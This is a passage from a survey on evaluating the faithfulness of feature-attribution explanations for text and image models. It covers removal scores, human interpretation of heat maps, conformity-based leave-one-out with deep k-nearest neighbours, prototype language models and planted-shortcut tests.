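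Jeripity Venkata (2026), in *Do Models Know Why They Changed Their Mind?*, reversed the usual test by asking whether the reasoning changes when the answer does. Eight models saw documents that contradicted known facts, under instructions that gave more or less weight to the models' own knowledge. In 71 cases, a model gave opposite answers to the same question under two instructions. The two pieces of reasoning had an average similarity of 0.784, close to the 0.817 found when the answers agreed and far above the 0.140 for unrelated questions. For example, one model described Tsutomu Seki both times as an astronomer who discovered comets and taught guitar, but accepted a document's false claim that he was a politician only once. However, the comparison left out phrases such as "the document says", which may be where the model gave its reason for trusting one source over the other.

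## Whether people's idea of good reasoning should count

Many of the explanations described so far are disturbing because the marked evidence makes no sense to people. Nobody would answer a question about Tesla's money from the word "did", or recognise a traffic light from a patch of sky. But the model may really have used evidence of that kind, so it is not obvious what is wrong with an explanation that marks it. The case against trusting such explanations because of their scores runs as follows:

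1. People who see a word marked as important take it to be the model's reason for its answer.
2. A good removal score shows only that the model's confidence falls without the marked words, or holds up when only those words are left.
3. Confidence can behave in this way when the marked words are nothing that people would call a reason.
4. So a good score does not show that the explanation gives the model's reason.

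### How people read "important"

The argument begins with a claim about readers. Hase and colleagues relied on a similar claim without testing it. Schuff, Jacovi and colleagues (2022) tested part of the argument's claim in *Human Interpretation of Saliency-based Explanation Over Text*. They showed each of 50 crowd workers 150 sentences from reviews, coloured as heat maps for a model that judges sentiment. The workers rated how important one word in each sentence was to the model, on a scale from 1 to 7. The colours were random, so they gave no clue to what a sensible model would do.

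Colour had by far the strongest effect on the ratings, so the workers mostly read the heat maps as intended. But the ratings also rose with word length, up to about eight letters, perhaps because a longer word has a larger coloured area. Strongly positive or negative words got higher ratings too. One worker gave a red full stop only a 3 because they couldn't see why it would matter. Schuff and colleagues suggest that people partly rate how important the word would be to them, which is an easier question.

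The effect of word length appeared again in a German study about fact-checking and in a third study that used real Integrated Gradients scores. The effect of positive or negative words did not reappear in the third study, and the German study didn't test it, so the evidence that people's own opinions distort their reading is weaker than the evidence that word length does. Replacing the colours with bar charts removed the effect of length.

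The workers rated how important words were, but were not asked whether a word was the model's reason. Jacovi, Bastings and colleagues (2022), in *Diagnosing AI Explanation Methods with Folk Concepts of Behavior*, argue from research in psychology that people fill in what an explanation leaves out. Suppose a heat map marks "Mexican" in the restaurant review "Best Mexican I've ever had!" One reader may assume that the model responds to the names of countries, and another that it responds to kinds of food. They would expect different results if the word were "Indian" or "fish", and the heat map doesn't show which reader is right. This is an argument about hypothetical readers, not an experiment. Together with the ratings, it makes the premise about readers plausible, but the premise is a little too strong, since some people discount a marked word that makes no sense to them.

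### What a removal score establishes

Almost by definition, a removal score shows only how the model's confidence behaves, but that is still a causal fact about the model, and it can count against an explanation. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) argues that an explanation needs a check that could refute it. If an explanation implies that removing "superb" must change the prediction, and the prediction stays the same without it, the explanation is wrong.

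Earlier experiments leave little doubt that a model's confidence can depend on things people would not call reasons. But people may fail to recognise real evidence. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019) studied inputs altered slightly to make a model give a wrong answer. They attribute the mistakes to patterns in the data that predict the right answer well but are brittle and incomprehensible to people. *Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction* (2020) discusses whether such patterns are real features of the world. It also describes experiments in which people guessed, well above chance, which labels a computer would give to most of the altered images. Whether a pattern counts as meaningless therefore depends partly on human eyesight and on how researchers ask the question.

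The larger problem is that the argument uses "reason" in two senses. In the conclusion, the model's reason is whatever led to its answer, while in the premise about confidence, a reason is something that people think supports the answer. The conclusion follows only if a model's answer can never be based on grounds that people would reject, and it clearly can be.

A better version of the argument does not depend on people's opinion of the evidence. A model's confidence can change when the marked words are removed, even if those words did not play the part in the original decision that the explanation implies. The black patches that changed a brain-scan diagnosis support this version, as does the wrapper that gave randomly marked words a high comprehensiveness score without changing how the model handled a complete review.

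### A faithful explanation of a bad decision

The strongest objection to the original argument is that a faithful explanation of a bad decision has to look unreasonable. Carter and colleagues mention a classifier that detected skin cancer partly from rulers, which appeared in photographs when dermatologists already suspected cancer. A hospital needs to see a heat map that marks the ruler, however absurd it looks, because one that marked the mole would satisfy the doctors and hide the fault. If researchers marked explanations down for looking unreasonable, they would favour misleading ones in the cases where an explanation could prevent harm. In their own work, Carter and colleagues chose not to favour pixels that people find sensible, because they wanted to report what the model used.

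Jacovi and Goldberg made this a rule for research. They argue that tests of faithfulness should use neither people's opinions of an explanation nor evidence marked by people. Nobody has a record of the model's true reasoning to judge an explanation against. Human annotations reflect what the model should have done, but an explanation also has to cover the model's wrong answers.

They add that better decisions by users don't prove that an explanation is faithful either. A system could mark random content words when the model is right and random punctuation when it is wrong. Users would learn to distrust answers with marked punctuation and make better decisions, even though the heat maps have nothing to do with how the model works.

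*A Unified Study of Machine Learning Explanation Evaluation Metrics* (2022) argues that an explanation's agreement with human reasoning gives no useful information about a model's inner workings, because human knowledge is independent of the model. Ju and colleagues give such agreement a little weight. Many attribution methods never use human annotations, so if their heat maps match the annotations, the match may come from the model. But it can also come from the input alone. A program that only traces the edges in a photograph will outline the main object, which looks like a plausible explanation of any classifier. Ju and colleagues agree that a mismatch is no evidence against a heat map.

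A study of brain scans shows that an explanation can have one of the two properties without the other. In *Localization Gains from Explanation Regularization Should Not Be Interpreted as Faithfulness Gains*, Akter, Dalla Mura and colleagues (2026) trained a network to distinguish three kinds of tumour in 3,064 images from 233 patients. They compared ordinary training with a method that also rewards consistent heat maps, so that flipping an image flips its heat map in the same way. Neither method used the tumour outlines that radiologists had drawn.

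| Measure | Ordinary training | Consistency training |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 93.6% | 94.9% |
| Images whose hottest pixel is inside the tumour | 27.2% | 36.0% |
| Share of the heat inside the tumour | 11.2% | 18.0% |
| Area under the insertion curve (higher is better) | 0.73 | 0.78 |
| Area under the deletion curve (lower is better) | 0.36 | 0.41 |
| Removal of whole regions (higher is better) | 0.57 | 0.57 |

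The heat maps overlapped more with the tumours, but scores improved on one removal test, got worse on another and stayed the same on a third. The results varied by about 0.04 to 0.07 between the five ways of splitting the patients, and Akter and colleagues used only one random seed. The study therefore shows that better overlap brought no consistent gain in faithfulness, but not that faithfulness stayed the same. The removal tests also compare two different networks, which may react differently to damaged images however good their heat maps are.

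The most informative results are for pituitary tumours. Both networks identified about 94% of them correctly, yet the hottest pixel was inside the tumour in only 7.1% of images with ordinary training and 12.7% with consistency training. Either the heat maps were wrong or the networks relied on something other than the tumour. Earlier researchers had shown that other information in this dataset, such as the choice of slice and the surrounding anatomy, is enough to predict the type of tumour. A faithful heat map might therefore highlight mostly areas outside the tumour, and a radiologist would probably reject it.

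The objection refutes the original argument, but it doesn't show that the scores are reliable. It applies only if the model bases its answer on a meaningless fragment, and a good score doesn't establish that. "Did" scores very well on sufficiency because the model gives the same answer when the rest of the question is removed. But the model may have used other words when it had the full question.

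### True of the model but misleading to the reader

In *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) later concluded that faithfulness alone is not enough. People who read an explanation learn about a chain of causes, but they also assume a purpose behind it, as they would with a human decision. An explanation that describes the causes correctly can still mislead if that assumption is false.

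Jacovi and Goldberg's main case is a system in which a selector chooses words from a text and passes only those words to a predictor. Researchers had considered the selected words faithful by construction because the predictor receives nothing else. In their hypothetical example, the system is given this review: "Interesting movie about the history of Iran, only disappointed that it's so short." The selector has learned that "Iran" often appears in negative reviews, so it classifies the review as negative. It then passes on "disappointed", because its training rewarded it for choosing words that people would choose, and the predictor outputs "negative".

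The predictor did receive only the word "disappointed". But a reader would conclude that the system had made an innocent mistake about that word, even though changing "Iran" to "Hawaii" would have reversed the answer.

Encoding can mislead in the same way, and Jacovi and Goldberg looked for signs of it in real systems. They trained a separate network to predict a system's answer from only the positions of the selected words. For one system, the network was right on 69.1% of film reviews, where chance is 50%, and on 41.4% of news articles, where chance is 25%. For another system, which trains its selector and predictor separately, the network was right on 54.2% of the film reviews. The positions carried some information about the answer, but as Jacovi and Goldberg note, this doesn't prove that the predictors used it.

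Readers can take marked words in at least two ways. They may see a summary, made before the decision and containing everything it is based on, or supporting evidence, chosen after the decision and not necessarily complete. Training a selector and predictor together does not guarantee that either reading is correct, because the selector may already have determined the prediction.

Jacovi and Goldberg propose a different order. The model first answers from the full text, a selector then picks some words, and a final check confirms that the model gives the same answer from those words alone. The words count only as supporting evidence. This prevents the selector from determining the answer, but the final check is essentially a sufficiency test, and the word "did" would pass it.

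They recognise that many sets of words can pass and that some will be more meaningful than others. To choose between them, they use the finding that people usually want to know why one thing happened rather than another. "He was thirsty" explains why someone drank water rather than nothing, but not why he drank water rather than tea. Good evidence for "positive" should likewise show why the model gave that answer rather than a particular alternative.

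In this reply, Jacovi and Goldberg reject plausibility as a goal for explanations even more firmly. Making a system convincing is a different goal from helping readers understand it, and when the model is wrong, a convincing explanation misleads readers as a lie would. Readers should understand what an explanation means, and they can then judge the model's reasoning themselves.

*A Theoretical Framework for AI Models Explainability with Application in Biomedicine* (2022) distinguishes evidence from its interpretation. A leave-one-out importance of 0.59 for "superb" has no meaning until someone interprets it. A reader who takes it to mean "deleting this word lowers the confidence by 0.59" is right, but one who concludes "the model liked the film because of this word" may be wrong. More exact wording would help, although the ratings Schuff and colleagues collected suggest that clear instructions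 don't prevent every misreading. Readers also differ, so an explanation that one person understands correctly may mislead another.

### What faithfulness leaves open

Shanklin and colleagues look for the missing meaning in how the explanation is used rather than in how readers interpret it. They argue that faithfulness is not fully specified. Everyone agrees that an explanation should be accurate about the model, but accuracy requires a definite claim, and a set of marked words doesn't contain one. Marking them could mean that the prediction depends on those words or that the words are enough to support it. Measuring faithfulness requires choosing which altered inputs to compare with the original, which response from the model counts in the explanation's favour, and how to combine the results.

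| Score | Altered inputs | Favourable response | Combination |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comprehensiveness | The text without the marked words | Confidence falls | None needed, as there is one comparison |
| Sufficiency | The marked words alone | Confidence stays high | None needed, as there is one comparison |
| Infidelity | Many alterations | The change matches the one the attributions predict | Average squared error |

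Suppose a model that handles negation correctly gives the review "Never dull, superb acting" a 0.95 probability of being positive. One explanation marks "superb" as important, and another marks "never".

| Marked word | Confidence on that word alone | Confidence without it | Sufficiency (lower is better) | Comprehensiveness (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| superb | 0.95 | 0.85 | 0.95 − 0.95 = 0 | 0.95 − 0.85 = 0.10 |
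| never | 0.40 | 0.55 | 0.95 − 0.40 = 0.55 | 0.95 − 0.55 = 0.40 |

"Superb" scores higher on sufficiency because it is clear praise by itself, while "never" scores higher on comprehensiveness because deleting it turns a compliment into a complaint. Both scores are correct, and which explanation a person should prefer depends on whether they want to know which word alone best supports the prediction or which word's removal would weaken it most.

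Shanklin and colleagues prove that the scores can disagree by comparing three explanations of one prediction from a model with four features. Each explanation is best on a different one of the three scores. The one that is best on infidelity gives every feature exactly its leave-one-out importance, but its top two features give the worst result of the three on both sufficiency (0.95) and comprehensiveness (0.70). Neither the pair that is best on sufficiency nor the pair that is best on comprehensiveness includes the feature whose removal lowers the probability most, by 0.60.

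Real comparisons also produce conflicting rankings. Sarpong and Commey cite a study by Tomsett and colleagues in which the method ranked highest by one score was often ranked lowest by another. Sarpong and Commey recommend using several different scores and reporting where they disagree. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) describes validating faithfulness as an open problem, because each test relies on its own assumptions and conclusions vary with the task and model.

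In *DocXEval*, Saifullah, Dembinsky and colleagues (2026) found moderate to strong agreement among several of the faithfulness scores. They tested 13 explanation methods with 17 scores on models that read documents as text, layout and image together, and judged infidelity and one other score unreliable. If Shanklin and colleagues are right, a low correlation with the other scores would not by itself make infidelity unreliable, because infidelity tests a different claim. Agreement can also come from a shared procedure. Occlusion, the method that did best overall in *DocXEval*, covers parts of the input and measures the effect, much as removal tests do.

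### Reasons for refusing credit

If no score is right for every purpose, we have to choose one based on its use. Shanklin and colleagues try this with the notices that American lenders send to people they refuse. The notices are meant to discourage discrimination by making lenders state their reasons, and to help applicants learn what to improve or spot errors in their records.

The procedure from Wells Fargo compares the applicant with an approved reference profile, which someone has to choose. Its designers illustrate it with a very favourable profile, at the 75th percentile of each factor, but the procedure allows others. Shanklin and colleagues argue for a profile close to the line between approval and refusal, because applicants should learn from the notice where they fell short of approval rather than how they differ from an excellent customer. The official guidance supports this view,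 since one of its example methods compares applicants with the average of those who scored at or slightly above the passing mark.

The purposes are less helpful when factors interact. In one example, a short credit history and heavy use of available credit together add 4 to the log-odds of default (the logit of "default" minus that of "no default"), but either one alone adds nothing. Late payments add 3 and recent credit inquiries add 2.5, whatever the other factors are.

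| Factor | Shapley value | Improvement if only this factor is corrected |
|---|---|---|
| Short credit history | 2 | 4 |
| Heavy use of credit | 2 | 4 |
| Late payments | 3 | 3 |
| Recent inquiries | 2.5 | 2.5 |

A notice with room for two reasons would list late payments and inquiries, yet correcting either of the other factors would help the applicant more. If the lender had the wrong figure for credit use, the applicant would have no reason to check it. Ranking factors by how much correcting each one alone would help would solve this case but fail in another. If two factors were both bad and either was enough to trigger a penalty, correcting only one would change nothing, and the notice might list neither. Shanklin and colleagues leave the question open and ask anyone who uses the Shapley ranking to justify it.

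Their account is limited in a way that matters for discrimination. It considers only tests that compare the model's outputs on different inputs, so the remaining disagreements are naturally about which inputs to compare and how. Take the lender who refused Alice because she was a woman and never looked at her bad credit. A second lender might check credit first, refuse anyone whose credit is bad, and then refuse women whose credit is good. The two lenders give the same answer to every possible application, so no removal score can tell them apart, but the first refused Alice for her gender and the second would refuse her for her credit. To find the difference, we have to see the steps each lender takes between application and decision. This supports the better version of the argument, and it doesn't depend on what people consider a good reason.

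### Faults in the model, the score and the reader's expectation

A fault lies in the model if it would remain even when the reader had an accurate explanation and understood it perfectly. The cancer classifier's reliance on rulers is an example. People's idea of good reasoning is a suitable standard for judging such faults and deciding whether to trust or repair a model, but it is the wrong standard for deciding whether an explanation describes the model correctly.

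The score is at fault if it changes while the explanation and the model's handling of the original input stay the same. The wrapper was designed to cause this, and a change of replacement rule can cause it by accident. A score can also be accurate but measure the wrong thing, as when leave-one-out gives zero to each of three redundant words of praise.

If every statement in the explanation is true and the reader still draws a false conclusion, as with "disappointed" in the review of the film about Iran, the mistake comes from the reader's expectation. The reader may not be to blame, though, because whoever presented a fall in confidence as "importance", or supporting evidence as a complete summary, encouraged the mistake.

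A single example can involve a fault in the model, a fault in the score and an unsupported conclusion by the reader. The model is too confident in its answer when the question is reduced to "did". The sufficiency score then makes "did" look like an excellent explanation of the answer to the full question. A reader who sees only "did" highlighted may believe that the model ignored every other word, though neither the model's behaviour nor the score shows this.

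## Replacing confidence with support from the training data

A model that answers the question "did" with a confidence of 0.91 probably had no such question in its training data. Softmax probabilities cannot show this, because they add up to one however strange the input is. Wallace and colleagues therefore kept leave-one-out but replaced confidence with conformity, the share of an input's most similar training examples that belong to the predicted class.

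### Deep k-nearest neighbours

The underlying method comes from image recognition, where Papernot and McDaniel (2018), in *Deep k-Nearest Neighbors*, used it to detect inputs that a network was not equipped to classify. Each layer of a network turns the input into a list of numbers, its representation of that input. The method leaves training alone and changes only how the network makes predictions:

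1. After training, run every training example through the network and store each layer's representation along with the example's label.
2. Run the new input through the network. At each layer, find the k stored examples with the most similar representations (k was 75).
3. For each possible answer, count the neighbours at all layers that have a different label. This count is the answer's nonconformity.
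4. Predict the answer with the lowest nonconformity.

With L layers, the conformity of answer y is

c(y | x) = (number of neighbours with label y) / (k × L)

Papernot and McDaniel judge whether a count is unusual by comparing it with the counts for about 750 labelled examples kept out of training. An answer's credibility is the share of those examples with at least as much nonconformity as the answer. If 300 of the 750 do, the credibility is 0.40.

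Accuracy hardly changed. It went from 99.2 to 99.1% on handwritten digits and from 90.6 to 90.9% on photographs of house numbers. The benefit appeared on unfamiliar images. When the house-number network received pictures of animals and vehicles, its average confidence was 52% and the average credibility 15%. (The two scales differ, since the highest of ten softmax probabilities can't be below 10%, while credibility can be zero.)

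Conformity can also mislead. Papernot and McDaniel altered images slightly so that their first-layer representations resembled those of another class, which changed the prediction for 70.0% of the house numbers. Many of the altered images became ambiguous to people too, so some of the changed predictions may not count as failures.

### Leave-one-out with conformity

Wallace and colleagues applied the method to text and measured the importance of a word as the fall in conformity when it goes:

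g(xᵢ) = c(y | x) − c(y | x without xᵢ)

They stored the model's predictions as labels, whereas Papernot and McDaniel stored the dataset's labels. Predictions suit an explanation better because conformity then reflects how the model treats similar examples, including those it gets wrong.

This example reuses the review "Dull plot, superb acting" and, for simplicity, considers only one layer. The neighbour counts are invented, and the last column repeats the earlier leave-one-out values.

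| Word removed | Positive neighbours out of 75 | Conformity | Importance by conformity | Importance by confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | 69 | 0.92 | | |
| superb | 21 | 0.28 | 0.64 | 0.59 |
| acting | 69 | 0.92 | 0 | 0.07 |
| plot | 69 | 0.92 | 0 | 0 |
| dull | 75 | 1.00 | −0.08 | −0.07 |

Removing "acting" shifts the representation slightly, but the nearest training examples have the same mix of labels as before, so the word gets no importance. Confidence, by contrast, changes with even a small shift in the logits.

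On six text tasks, the model was at most 0.4 percentage points less accurate with neighbours than with softmax. The two versions can still give different answers, and conformity explains the one that uses neighbours. Yadav and Chaudhuri (2021), in *Behavior of k-NN as an Instance-Based Explanation Method*, checked how often the nearest training image had the label that the network predicted. At the last layer, the labels matched for 99.8% of handwritten digits but only 88.1% of CIFAR-10 photographs. At the first layer, they matched for 32.8% of CIFAR-10 photographs. Conformity weights all the layers it uses equally, so early layers could add neighbours that have little to do with the decision.

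### Fewer marked words

The heat maps in Wallace and colleagues' examples highlight fewer words when they use conformity. In "an intelligent fiction about learning through cultural clash", confidence and the gradient both highlighted nearly half the words, including "fiction" and "clash", while conformity concentrated on a few. Across the film-review test set, they divided each word's importance by the total for its sentence and counted the words whose share was above 0.05. Sentences averaged 20.23 words, of which confidence highlighted an average of 5.79, the gradient 5.32 and conformity 3.65.

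A shorter list is not necessarily a better one, since a method that marked one random word per sentence would do best in this comparison. Part of the difference may also come from scoring each word by its share of the total fall in confidence. When a model is almost certain, the falls might add up to only 0.01, so a fall of 0.001 would be a tenth of the total and count as a highlight. Conformity can't change by such small amounts, because it is calculated from five layers of 75 neighbours and so moves in steps of 1/375.

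A second test concerned words whose usual sentiment is misleading. Wallace and colleagues took positive reviews containing "great", replaced it with "awesome", "wonderful" or "impressive", and put "terribly" in front. In each of the resulting 66 examples, they ranked the words from most negative to most positive. "Terribly" had an average rank of 1.1 with the gradient, 1.68 with confidence and 7.9 with conformity. Many words probably have no effect on conformity, and such a word would get a middling rank.

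The test measures how plausible an explanation seems to people. They would agree that "terribly" is not a criticism in "terribly impressive", but the classifier may still count the word against the film. Wallace and colleagues had no standard measure of quality, so they judged the example heat maps by eye, which also measures plausibility.

### Words that give away the label

Their test on SNLI uses words that other researchers had listed as giving away the labels in this dataset, such as "nobody". If the model exploits these artifacts, a good explanation should rank them highly, even though no person would accept them as reasons. The test therefore does not depend on what people find reasonable. The table shows the average rank of some of these words, where 1 means most important.

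| Label | Word | Rank by conformity | Rank by confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Follows | animal | 2.00 | 4.73 |
| Follows | outside | 4.08 | 4.80 |
| Neither | tall | 1.09 | 2.61 |
| Neither | competition | 2.33 | 5.56 |
| Contradiction | nobody | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Contradiction | sleeping | 1.64 | 2.34 |
| Contradiction | no | 2.53 | 5.74 |

Conformity ranked 14 of the 15 listed words higher than confidence did, and the two tied on "nobody". Individual heat maps fit this pattern. In one, the model wrongly predicted that "a man is wearing a black shirt" follows from a sentence about a man in a blue shirt, and conformity gave high importance to "wearing" instead of the colour.

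This is the best evidence for the method, because one that only favoured sensible-looking words would have done well on "terribly" but badly here. But the list shows which words predict the label in the dataset, and a model that reads both sentences may not rely on all of them. Both rankings could also be correct, one for the softmax classifier and the other for the version that uses neighbours.

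### What conformity leaves unsolved

The new measure is still a change in support for the prediction when something is removed, so it inherits several problems. Wallace and colleagues found that sometimes no word gets significant importance when the evidence is redundant, as in a review that praises a film in four ways. They accept this in exchange for marking fewer irrelevant words. Saturation can be worse than with confidence, because conformity doesn't change as long as every neighbour has the predicted label.

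Using conformity also doesn't make a review with a missing word any more familiar to the network. Conformity counts the labels of the 75 nearest neighbours, however distant they are, so a meaningless fragment could get a conformity of 1 if those neighbours all share a label. The pictures of animals suggest that strange inputs often have mixed neighbours, but those pictures were much stranger than a sentence with a missing word. Wallace and colleagues could have tested this directly by running input reduction with conformity, for example on the hypothesis that shrank to "dancing", but they didn't.

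The method also wouldn't have worked on the question "did", because it needs a fixed-size representation and an answer chosen from a list. It therefore doesn't cover translation or finding an answer in a paragraph.

Converting conformity to credibility did not improve the heat maps either, for a reason similar to the one for temperature scaling with two answers. Credibility never falls when conformity rises, so the conversion cannot reverse the ranking of two words.

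Finally, the method needs the training data and is slow. Each word removed requires a new search at each layer, in addition to the usual extra run of the model. *Fast and Accurate Explanations of Distance-Based Classifiers by Uncovering Latent Explanatory Structures* (2025) points out that a nearest-neighbour decision changes in jumps and has no useful gradient, so the gradient shortcut is unavailable. That paper avoids this problem by rewriting a two-class neighbour classifier as an equivalent small network.

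### Are the neighbours themselves an explanation?

Another option is to show people the neighbours instead of a heat map. Papernot and McDaniel did this for a photograph of Barack Obama throwing an American football, which a well-known network had labelled "basketball". Earlier researchers had used the photograph as an example of bias related to skin colour. The ten nearest training images in that class showed seven black and three white basketball players, with a ball of similar colour in the air. These neighbours led Papernot and McDaniel to suspect that the ball mattered, but they still had to test this by cropping it out, which changed the prediction to "racket".

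Neighbours that make sense to people are harder to find for text. Wallace and colleagues found none in either the film reviews or SNLI. Rajani, Krause and colleagues had more success with BERT in *Explaining and Improving Model Behavior with k Nearest Neighbor Representations* (2020). The neighbours of one misclassified SNLI example were contradictions that mentioned colours, and LIME confirmed that the model was using the colour words.

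The review *Interpreting Deep Learning Models in Natural Language Processing* (Sun, Yang and colleagues, 2021) describes the nearest neighbours as the training examples that contribute most to a prediction. Experiments disagree on whether this is true. Rajani and colleagues removed the 10% of training examples that appeared most often as neighbours and retrained BERT. Accuracy fell by 4.6%, compared with 1.2% after removing random examples. The frequent neighbours evidently matter to the model as a whole, but the test doesn't show that any one of them contributed to a particular prediction.

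Yadav and Chaudhuri tested that link on images. For each of 500 test images, they removed its nearest neighbours from the training data and trained a new network. On CIFAR-10, removing one neighbour changed 21.2% of the predictions, and removing 20 changed 19.5%. If the neighbours were responsible, removing more of them should have had a larger effect. Most of the changes probably came from retraining itself, though the paper gives no results for retraining with nothing removed.

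### Language models in 2025 and 2026

Little work has applied conformity to large language models, and no published experiment seems to have used it to score the words of a prompt. New methods for scoring prompt words still rely on the probability of the output, including Shilpika and colleagues' method and *DeltaTrace* (2026). *DeltaTrace* replaces prompt tokens with an end-of-sequence token and divides the resulting change in the response's score among the replaced tokens.

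One obstacle is storage. If a layer represents each token with 4,096 numbers of two bytes each, the representations of a trillion training tokens take up about 8 petabytes per layer. Outsiders also usually lack access to both the training data and the representations.

The most direct descendant of Deep k-nearest neighbours is CONFIDE, the method in *Uncertainty-Aware Transformers* (Vellore and Jha, 2026). Vellore and Jha applied it to versions of BERT and RoBERTa, which are small, older models. Using a single layer, CONFIDE compares an input's average distance to the nearest training examples of one class with its distance to the nearest examples of the other classes. It then returns every answer that the training data supports well enough, and this set should include the right answer at a chosen rate.

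The results were uneven. With RoBERTa-base, accuracy on film reviews rose from 93.2% to 93.5%, but on MultiRC, a reading-comprehension dataset, it fell from 74.7% to 43.0%. With the smallest BERT, CONFIDE labelled 906 of 1,237 "false" examples in BoolQ as "true". It also ran out of memory on long texts with the largest model. Vellore and Jha show users the neighbours of each input, but describe them as a check on plausibility and consistency, "not a causal explanation".

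Other researchers use a language model's representations to find the training data behind its output. *On Representational and Functional Alignment of Training Data Attribution Methods* (Schoenegger and Roth, 2026) compared 12 methods for finding this data on seven fine-tuned language models. Some methods looked for training documents with similar internal representations, while others used gradients to estimate how training on a document would affect the output. Agreement between the different kinds of method was low and varied with the task. This shows that calling a document similar inside the model is a different claim from calling it influential according to the gradient. The study did not retrain the models to find out which documents mattered, so it doesn't show which kind of method is right.

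*TokenShapley* (2025) uses nearest neighbours to assign credit to tokens in the context. Language models have no nearest-neighbour step, so the method adds one that searches stored internal representations, each paired with the token that followed it. As with conformity, the explanation describes the added predictor more directly than the original model.

*NeuroFaith* (2025) uses a language model's representations to check the model's explanations of its own answers. Its score is the share of concepts in the explanation that matter inside the model. One version tests only whether a concept can be detected in the representations, and another tests whether it influences the prediction. This difference matters because a model can represent information without using it.

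Some developers have instead built the link to training data into the model. In Ley, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), *Prototype Language Models*, each prediction draws on a few prototypes, which are learned representations that training keeps close to those of real text. The logits are an exact sum:

logits = contribution of the remainder + sum of (similarity to prototype × logits of prototype)

The remainder is whatever the active prototypes do not capture. Models with up to 1.6 billion parameters did better than comparable ordinary models or came within 2.5 percentage points of them on average. These models use resemblance to training examples to compute their answers, unlike conformity, which a softmax classifier does not use to compute its answer. But the sum covers only the last step, so it shows which kinds of training text the final representation resembles but not which words of the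 prompt produced it.

Steerling-8B, the model in Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026), *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, was designed to be interpretable and can retrieve similar training data for its output, but it still uses removal to explain the role of the prompt. It scores each input token by its effect compared with a mask. The model was trained to fill in masked tokens, so masked prompts at least resemble its training inputs.

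## Tests with planted evidence and tests of what people can predict

Conformity doesn't use the model's confidence, but computing it still requires running the model on texts with words missing. Tests that count changed answers have the same drawback. A more radical approach compares the explanation with a fact that researchers know independently, instead of grading it by the model's outputs. Human annotations don't establish what the model used, so researchers have built cases in which they know beforehand what it must have used.

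### Planting the evidence

In tests with planted evidence, researchers alter the training data so that a model can succeed only by using a particular feature, then check whether an explanation finds that feature. *Will You Find These Shortcuts?* (Bastings, Ebert and colleagues, 2021) describes a protocol for doing this with text classifiers. In one example, four methods explained the same prediction about a film. One gave the word "eastwood" the highest score in the sentence, two gave it the lowest, and the fourth put it in the middle. A developer who suspected that the model linked certain names to good reviews could not have told from these scores whether it did.

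The protocol has six steps:

1. Choose a rule, such as "the order of two invented words determines the label".
2. Copy some texts from a real dataset, insert the invented words at random places and label the copies by the rule. Adding them makes the dataset 20% larger.
3. Train one model on the mixed data and another of the same design on the original data.
4. Test both on new texts that all contain the invented words. The first model should nearly always be right, and the second should do no better than chance.
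5. Have each explanation method rank the words in these texts.
6. Check how high the planted words rank.

In step 4, the models trained on mixed data scored at least 99.7% and the others scored 50%, so nothing else in the texts gave the label away. The copied reviews got their new labels at random, so their sentiment often contradicted the rule, and a model that relied on sentiment would have failed. For the rules that involve two words, Bastings and colleagues also put single invented words into ordinary reviews without changing the labels, so that one invented word would not be enough to mark a text as artificial. Because the model has trained on texts like these, the test itself needs no out-of-distribution input.

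They grade each ranking in two ways and average the results over all texts:

precision = (number of planted words among the top k) / k

rank = the smallest r for which the top r words include every planted word

Here k is the number of planted words. Suppose the invented words are "zib" and "wug", and a review is positive if "wug" comes first. The review becomes "Dull wug plot, superb zib acting", and two explanations rank its words as follows.

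| Words from most to least important | Precision | Rank |
|---|---|---|
| wug, superb, zib, dull, acting, plot | 1/2 | 3 |
| wug, superb, dull, acting, plot, zib | 1/2 | 6 |

Both explanations have one planted word in their top two, but a developer would have to read the second explanation's whole list to find the other planted word.

The table below gives the precision on film-review sentences for BERT and for an LSTM, an older kind of network that reads a text word by word. In the "context" rule, a word determines the label only if another particular word is also present.

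| Method | BERT: one word / context / order | LSTM: one word / context / order |
|---|---|---|
| Length of the gradient | 0.99 / 0.99 / 1.00 | 0.95 / 0.50 / 0.51 |
| Gradient times embedding | 0.29 / 0.58 / 0.31 | 1.00 / 0.76 / 0.92 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.71 / 0.58 / 0.71 | 1.00 / 0.87 / 0.71 |
| LIME | 0.98 / 0.88 / 0.77 | 1.00 / 0.84 / 0.85 |

The second row is the shortcut for leave-one-out that input reduction uses. It always found the single planted word in the LSTM but only 29% of the time in BERT. Gradient length was the best method for BERT and the worst for the LSTM whenever the rule involved two words. All these figures come from one training run per model.

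The best method for BERT came last among the real methods on removal scores in Zhou and Shah's comparison, so a developer relying on those scores would have avoided it. Planted tests can also give conflicting results. In Zhou and Shah's planted test, the same method often missed a word planted in only one class of texts, but LIME always found it.

Zhou and Shah see one clear advantage in planted evidence. Unlike with comprehensiveness, nobody can search for the explanation with the highest precision without the list of planted words, which the researchers keep secret. This protection is incomplete, because a program that marked every word missing from the dictionary would get perfect precision on "zib" and "wug" without consulting the model. Zhou and Shah planted ordinary words such as "excellent", which that program would miss.

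### An example the model did not need

Ye, Kuribayashi and colleagues (2024), in *Can Input Attributions Explain Inductive Reasoning in In-Context Learning?*, planted evidence in the prompt instead of the training data. They gave language models a list of worked examples to learn a rule from. Examples such as "aa → aaaa" and "hh → hhhh" fit two rules, adding two letters or doubling their number. A single example, "vvv → vvvvv", fits only the adding rule, so the answer for "i" is "iii". A good explanation of that answer should rank the deciding example first. The six models had 2 to 27 billion parameters and date from 2023 and 2024.

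Leave-one-out generally did best, which is unsurprising because deleting the deciding example makes the question ambiguous. But it often failed. To find out why, Ye and colleagues deleted the deciding example and recorded how often Gemma-2-2B still answered correctly.

| Task | Accuracy without the deciding example, when the first / second rule is right | Leave-one-out ranks the example first |
|---|---|---|
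| Add letters, or multiply them | 34.5% / 65.5% | 92.2% |
| Pick the letter in a fixed position, or the odd one out | 98.0% / 0.5% | 56.0% |
| Go by the verb form, or by the first word | 98.0% / 2.0% | 50.0% |
| Go by an adjective, or by capital letters | 68.5% / 31.5% | 51.1% |

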